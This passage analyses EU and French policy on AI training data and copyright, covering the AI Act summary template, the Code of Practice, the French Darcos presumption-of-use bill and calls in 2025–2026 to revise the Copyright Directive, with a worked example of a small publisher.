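The table compares these texts with the demands that the CSPLA's experts made in December 2024 and those in the culture ministers' note and the French ministry's press release of May 2025.

| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dated URLs for crawled content | The CSPLA's experts | Refused: the provider names some domains and the months of collection |
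| Unique identifiers such as ISBNs | The Council note and the ministry, as compulsory; the CSPLA's experts, where identifiers exist | Refused: the template has no field for them |
| Prior authorisation by rightsholders | The Council note and the ministry | Refused: the Code restates existing law, including the exception |
| Collection method and legal basis | The CSPLA's experts | Partly met: the provider describes its crawlers but need not give a legal basis |
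| Compliance policy inside the summary | The CSPLA's experts | Partly met: the provider describes its handling of opt-outs, but need not summarise the whole policy |
| Contact point | The CSPLA's experts | Met: the template asks for contact details, and signatories of the Code also name a contact for rightsholders |
| Firm duties in place of "reasonable efforts" | Rightsholders and the French Sénat; not the ministry, the CSPLA or the Council note | Partly met: firmer on piracy sites and opt-outs, but the check on third-party datasets is gone |

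The ministry did worst on the demands it had made in its own name. Its May press release made two specific requests, for compulsory identifiers and prior authorisation, and both failed. Only the request for identifiers had been realistic, and the note from the Council of the EU had described identifiers as necessary for rightsholders to exercise their rights fully.

The CSPLA's experts did better, since the template comes close to the account of opt-outs they had proposed. It even covers which opt-outs the suppliers of third-party datasets respected. France cannot take all the credit, because the January outline already had a part on opt-outs and the Commission received comments from 111 organisations and authorities.

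### What a small publisher could find out

Suppose a small French publisher had several of its novels on its website and blocked AI crawlers in its robots.txt file on 1 March 2025. A large developer crawled the web from January to June of that year. It also trained on a free collection of 200,000 pirated books that someone else compiled, which includes the publisher's whole catalogue.

Under the scheme that Bensamoun and colleagues proposed, the publisher could search the summary for its own web address and find each page with the date it was collected. A page dated 12 April would show that the crawler had ignored the opt-out. To find out whether the text had survived filtering, the publisher would have to ask the developer's contact point or complain to the AI Office.

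For the pirated collection, the summary would give a name, a date, a description and the developer's claimed legal basis. Whether the publisher could find its own books depends on how much of the experts' proposal the AI Office adopted. The request to list contents by ISBN was for datasets without a link, and it was only one of the further questions that the Office could add. Pirated files also often lack an ISBN.

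Under the final template, the publisher would first look for its domain in the top 10%. It might be there, since a few complete novels could contain more text than many websites do. If so, the publisher would know that the developer had trained on its content, because the template covers only domains whose content was actually used for training. It could not learn this from the CSPLA's list. But the summary would give the collection period as January to June, which includes two months before the opt-out. The publisher would not know which pages the developer had copied, or when.

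A publisher can reconstruct much of the list of dated URLs that the Commission refused if it has kept its server records and the crawler identified itself correctly. The template requires developers to name their crawlers, and a website's server normally records which crawler visited which page and when. If the developer has signed the Code, the publisher could then lodge a substantiated complaint. If the publisher's domain is not among those the developer listed, the publisher can ask whether the developer used content from it. The Commission recommends that providers answer such requests but does not oblige them to.

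None of this helps with the pirated books. At roughly 100,000 tokens each, the 200,000 books contain about 20 billion tokens. If the developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text datasets, the collection makes up 0.2% of them, far below the 3% threshold. The developer would only have to include it in a general description of its smaller datasets, which "could" mention that they contain copyright-protected content. If the developer had instead obtained the collection privately from a supplier, it would have to name the collection only if it was publicly known and one of the main datasets.

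The voluntary requests would not help either, because they concern content that rightsholders have themselves made available on particular domains. A complaint under the Code would also be difficult, since the Code no longer has a specific commitment on third-party datasets. The publisher could bring infringement proceedings, in which EU law gives it a right to certain information, but it would first need some reason to suspect this developer.

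According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary will help rightsholders assess how far a provider respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining. This is plausible for the publisher's own website. But the publisher might not learn that the pirated collection existed, although that is where the developer most clearly lacked lawful access.

### The minister's claim and the reactions to the package

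On 30 July, a coalition of rightsholders (2025) rejected the Code, the template and the Commission's guidelines. Its forty organisations, which represented authors, performers, journalists, publishers and producers, called the outcome "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". They complained that the Commission had largely ignored their views, to the sole benefit of AI companies, and asked the European Parliament and the member states to challenge the process.

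The coalition overstated its case on the Code, because the drafters had replaced the "reasonable efforts" wording on piracy sites and given the complaints procedure some substance. Its case was stronger on the template, which it said would not give sufficient transparency about the majority of works used for training, since the 10% limit on domains remained. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) also criticised the template, after repeated calls for more detail.

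Dati's statement came five days later, on 4 August. CEPIC published it in English as a reaction to the coalition's declaration. In the French original, the Ministry of Culture presents the result as a negotiating success, saying "nous avons obtenu" (we obtained) the full incorporation of the French positions on copyright into the Code. Its grounds are that the Code neither replaces copyright law nor exempts anyone from it, and that it includes "the prohibition of any training on pirate sites".

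The claim about copyright law is correct. One recital of the chapter states that adherence to the Code "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law, and the commitments repeat this. A developer that followed robots.txt but ignored an opt-out in another valid form therefore could not defend itself in court by citing the Code. But France hardly needed to win this point, because recital 108 of the AI Act and the recitals of the third draft already left copyright law untouched.

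The claim about pirate sites is wrong as stated. The Code binds only its signatories, and the measure covers only crawling, by them or on their behalf, of sites that a court or authority has already recognised as large-scale, repeat infringers. It does not forbid training on a pirated collection in a third-party dataset, like the one in the publisher's case, though developers who do so may still infringe copyright under the 2019 directive.

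The piracy clause was not new either. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the restrictions on crawling pirated content as consistent with the previous draft. The drafters made the clause firmer, and French officials may have asked for this privately, but the ministry's May press release did not mention piracy sites.

Dati did not mention the template, although the Commission had published it eleven days earlier and had rejected the ministry's request for identifiers. She also declared that any use of a protected work in AI systems requires authorisation and payment, which disregards the text and data mining exception. "Fully" is therefore accurate only if the French positions consisted of the two points Dati listed.

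The European Commission (2025) made a similar point in its own defence when it replied to the Sénat on 18 August. It said that the duty to have a copyright policy is linked to copyright law but distinct from it. The Code's measures are preventive, so they involve a degree of proportionality, and rightsholders can still sue over individual infringements. Dati had counted the separation from copyright law as a French gain, but the Commission used it to explain why the Code could demand less than that law does.

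The argument is convincing for crawling but less so for third-party datasets. A developer chooses those one at a time and could ask about their origin before using them. The Commission did not explain why the Code no longer required this. The reference to the courts also relies on rightsholders being able to find out whom to sue, which the summary was partly meant to help them do. On the summary, the letter referred in general terms to the balance between rightsholders' interests and trade secrets but did not discuss the senators' demand for URLs and dates.

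The letter does support Dati's claim that France took part in the negotiations. The Commission wrote that France, like all the member states, had been closely involved in drawing up the Code through a working group of the AI Act's board. It added that the board had then found the Code adequate, after an assessment in which every member state could give its opinion.

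## From the Code to new legislation, August 2025 to December 2026

While the Commission was finishing the Code and the template, the French government was trying to get AI developers and rightsholders to agree on payment. The talks ended in November 2025 without an agreement. French senators then proposed a law that would make it easier to sue developers, and a year later France joined fourteen other states in asking the Commission for new copyright legislation.

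### The talks of 2025

Dati and Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital technology, opened the talks on 2 June 2025. The biggest technology companies attended, and *Conciliation between AI and rights holders* (Szczepanski, 2025) called their attendance a major success for the two ministers. Marc Bourreau, an economist at Télécom Paris, and Maxime Boutron, of the Council of State, were to lead the discussions until November. *Launch of consultation* (Blocman, 2025) lists their subjects: the use of data from culture and the media, good practice in negotiating licences, ways of paying rightsholders, and opt-outs that developers could find more easily.

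The Ministère de la Culture ruled out new proposals on a single register of opt-outs and on the balance between trade secrets and the AI Act's transparency duty, because both matters belonged to European negotiations. This kept the talks from interfering with the negotiations in Brussels, where the template was still unfinished, but it also excluded transparency, on which licences largely depended. A developer has little reason to pay for a novel if its publisher cannot find out that the developer used it. When the template came out in July with less detail than the rightsholders wanted, the participants had no mandate to make up for it.

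The talks ended in late November with the finding that value-sharing does not happen spontaneously, according to the Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026), a committee's brief on the bill that followed. The brief adds that the developers' reading of the text and data mining exception was holding up contracts. A company that believes the exception covers its copying will see no need for a licence.

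In their July 2025 report for the Sénat, Evren and colleagues had already recommended a bill if the talks failed and, if the bill failed too, a tax on the turnover of AI providers in France. This may have put some pressure on the developers, but it also gave rightsholders a reason to hold out, since they could expect a law that would strengthen their position.

### How the presumption would work

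Laure Darcos, one of the three senators behind that report, sponsored the bill. The idea came from the second of the CSPLA missions Dati set up in 2024, in which Bensamoun and another professor, Joëlle Farchy, studied payment for cultural content. The Sénat passed the bill unanimously in April 2026.

Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) quotes the Darcos bill's single article. In any civil dispute, a court would presume that the provider of an AI model or system had used a protected work if any indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work.

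Rightsholders currently have to prove that their work was used, which the training-data summary was supposed to make easier. The bill would leave the summary as it is and shift the burden of proof away from rightsholders.

A small publisher's novels might be in a pirated collection that the developer need not name in its summary. If the developer's chatbot, asked about one of the novels, produced a page of it almost word for word, the publisher could present that page in court. If the judge found it plausible that the developer had trained on the novel, the developer would have to show that it had not, for instance by searching its training data.

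The court would presume only that the developer had used the book, not that it had infringed copyright, so the developer could still argue that the text and data mining exception covered the copying. But a party that relies on an exception normally has to show that it meets the conditions, and one condition here is lawful access. The developer would therefore probably have to reveal where it got the book, which the template had allowed it to leave out.

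The bill would also make the existing summary more useful. A developer's list of domains, or a server record of its crawler's visits, is an indication relating to development, so a publisher could use either to trigger the presumption without extracting any particular text from the model.

Rightsholders would have more trouble if they had neither of these and the model did not reproduce their work. A model is unlikely to reproduce little-known books, which it may have processed only once. Signatories of the Code also commit to preventing unlawful reproduction of training content, and the better they do this, the less evidence a court will have that a work was used.

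The Sénat lists content "in the style of" an author among the possible triggers, along with verbatim extracts, resemblances and technical expertise. Imitation is weaker evidence than the other three. Copyright does not protect a style as such, and a model could learn a famous novelist's style from quotations, reviews and parodies. The article itself requires only that the use be plausible, so judges would have to decide how much an imitation proves.

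Opponents had also argued that the bill was unconstitutional and contrary to EU law. The Council of State, which advises on bills, found in its opinion of 19 March 2026 that it was neither, subject to some adjustments. The senators argue that the EU governs the substance of copyright, but that a member state may adapt its rules of evidence to make EU rights effective. The committee therefore replaced "exploited" with "used" in the text, because "exploited" suggested the right of reproduction, which is a matter of EU law.

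### The opposition and the missed vote

The bill met more resistance outside the Sénat. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, opposed it, citing technological sovereignty, industrial competitiveness and defence, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d’auteur* (2026). He preferred a tax. AFNUM, which represents the digital industry, called for the two sides to "négocier plutôt que plaider" (negotiate rather than litigate). Manufacturers also warned that some models might leave France, but Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026) noted that they gave no example.

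The competitiveness argument has some merit, although the presumption would also apply to American and Chinese developers. A company based in France is easier to sue there, and a large foreign rival can more easily afford French lawsuits. The link to defence is indirect, since it depends on litigation weakening Mistral's models in general.

AFNUM's call to negotiate is less convincing because six months of talks had just ended without a shared solution. The senators wanted the presumption partly to encourage negotiation, since a developer with a licence has less to fear from a claim. AFNUM could reply that some rightsholders would sue before negotiating, especially since the committee had extended the presumption to cases already before the courts.

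Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece, objected that the bill would demand the impossible by making AI developers prove they had not used a work. The senators answered that companies whose business is processing data on a massive scale can hardly claim to be unable to do this. Their answer is fair for a developer that has kept its training data and can search it for a given text, but less fair for one that deleted an older model's data before anyone proposed the presumption.

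It hardly works for a company that builds a product on somebody else's model. The committee named the providers of AI systems as well as the providers of models, to cover the whole chain, so a start-up that sells a writing assistant based on a large developer's model might have to prove what was in training data it has never seen. The bill would not oblige the developer to help.

Mensch's tax resembles the senators' last resort. With a tax, nobody would have to prove which works a company had used. But companies that had already paid for licences would also owe it unless the law exempted them, and authors who did not want a model trained on their books would receive money instead of a right to refuse.

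The Socialist group put the bill on the National Assembly's agenda for 19 November 2026, a day when the group could choose the texts for debate. Burnod (2026) reported in *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d’auteur* that the bill had slipped to seventh place on 17 November. The next day, the cultural affairs committee adopted a compromise amendment meant to make a debate possible. Burnod (2026) still considered it uncertain in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* that the full Assembly would reach the bill.

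President Macron's party group, EPR, had already tried to slow the bill down. The far-right Rassemblement National then did the same with a series of sub-amendments, according to *PPL Darcos* (Burnod, 2026). The deputies ran out of time on 19 November and did not vote, so the bill is still pending but needs another place on the agenda. Even if they had passed it that day, it would not have become law, because a bill amended by the Assembly must go back to the Sénat.

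### France and the revision of the Copyright Directive

The National Assembly had meanwhile raised its own concerns with the European Commission in an opinion on the impact of AI on culture. In a reply of 27 October 2025, the European Commission (2025) called the mining exceptions a balanced framework and presented the opt-out as a possible source of income. It announced a study to prepare a review of the Copyright Directive, but did not promise to change the law.

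On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI with 460 votes in favour. The German member Axel Voss was rapporteur. The Council of the European Union's *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (2026) quotes the resolution's finding that current law is "insufficient to address the challenge of licensing copyrighted material for GenAI". Parliament called for an additional legal framework and accused providers of widespread infringement, including the use of pirated sources. The resolution did not bind the Commission, but it explicitly mentioned a presumption of use, so Darcos's idea now had support beyond France.

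The Commission's answer, *Suite donnée à la résolution non législative du Parlement européen*, went further than its letter to the Assembly. The Commission still described the opt-out as part of a balanced approach, but it committed to examining whether the mining exceptions are justified in present conditions. It also said it would consider whether rightsholders need other ways to get the information required for licensing and enforcement. A case on the meaning of Article 4 was pending before the Court of Justice (C-250/25).

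On 12 May 2026, Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain presented a note to the EU's culture ministers asking for a thorough assessment of copyright law. Ernest Urtasun, the Spanish minister, wanted to clarify the scope of Article 4 and the conditions for training on protected works, and to make models more transparent. The governments that spoke supported this approach, according to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI*, and Croatia asked for a "fast and targeted" revision. Henna Virkkunen, representing the Commission, was willing to consider new measures.

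France had not signed the note. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI and Copyright* that France hardly took part in the debate and that its culture minister was absent. A year before, France had at least orally supported the four governments that raised the subject, according to the Council of the EU. GESAC, a federation of authors' collecting societies across Europe, thanked Spain for bringing the issue to the Council (GESAC, 2026).

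The next day, the Commission published a call for evidence on the directive, under the project title "targeted initiative for a better copyright environment". The European Pirate Party's *Consultation Feedback* (2026) responds to that call. When Germany began to collect support for a joint appeal in November, the governments were therefore asking the Commission to turn an existing review into a legislative proposal.

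Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported on 17 November that eleven governments were calling for new rules. Two days later, twelve were expected to back the appeal, and French rightsholders were pressing President Macron, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu and Catherine Pégard, who had succeeded Dati as culture minister, to support it, according to *IA et droit d’auteur* (Burnod, 2026). This pressure suggests that France had not yet committed itself the day before the ministers met.

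France was one of fifteen governments that put the subject on the ministers' agenda on 20 November. *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* (Schlinger, 2026) names it along with Germany, Austria, the Netherlands and Spain, and *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hesse, 2026) also lists it as a supporter. The governments asked the Commission to propose a law as soon as possible so that creators receive fair payment when AI companies use their work. Wolfram Weimer, the German commissioner for culture, also wanted more transparency about training data and better enforcement, while keeping lawful access to protected content for AI companies.

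A revised directive could require prior authorisation by rightsholders, which the French ministry had asked for in May 2025 but the Code could not introduce. Legislators could also provide fair payment without prior authorisation, by keeping the exception and attaching a compulsory payment to it. France's support for the appeal therefore does not show which of the two it wants.

The appeal creates no duties for AI companies until the Commission proposes a law and the Parliament and the member states adopt it. On 1 December, members of the European Parliament adopted a recommendation on AI and culture by 21 votes with three abstentions, according to Schlinger (2026), in *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*. Two days later, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported a German-led call by thirteen countries to make AI companies pay creators.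 It is unclear whether this was a new appeal or the earlier one with the countries counted differently.

### The summaries and the AI Office

Until the law changes, rightsholders depend on the summaries that providers publish and on the AI Office's supervision of them. The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The transition period for older models has not ended, but developers replace their models quickly, so the duty to publish a summary already applies to many models now in use.

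The European Commission said in its answer to Parliament that the Office would check whether summaries conform to the template. The Office would also supervise all providers under Article 53, including those, such as Meta, that had not signed the Code.

Such checks can lead a provider to add a missing list of domains or clarify an answer that is too vague for the form, but not to give details that the form does not request. A summary that never mentions the pirated collection in the publisher's case could therefore pass. If a provider wrongly left out a large dataset, the Office would need the company's internal documents to notice.

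The AI Office is not publicly known to have made any decision on a training-data summary in its first four months with these powers. No known survey of the published summaries shows how fully providers complete the form or whether rightsholders have been able to use the summaries in a claim.

Opt-outs may improve sooner than the summaries. The Commission has been bringing the parties together to agree on which signals besides robots.txt should count under the Code. It was also close to finishing a study of a register that would identify works by digital fingerprints computed from their content. Such a register could help when somebody else has uploaded a song, a case where robots.txt cannot protect it.

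The Commission also intends to review the template if experience shows a need. It could add an ISBN field or require providers to list more domains without a new directive, though recital 107 and trade secret protection would still limit what it could demand.
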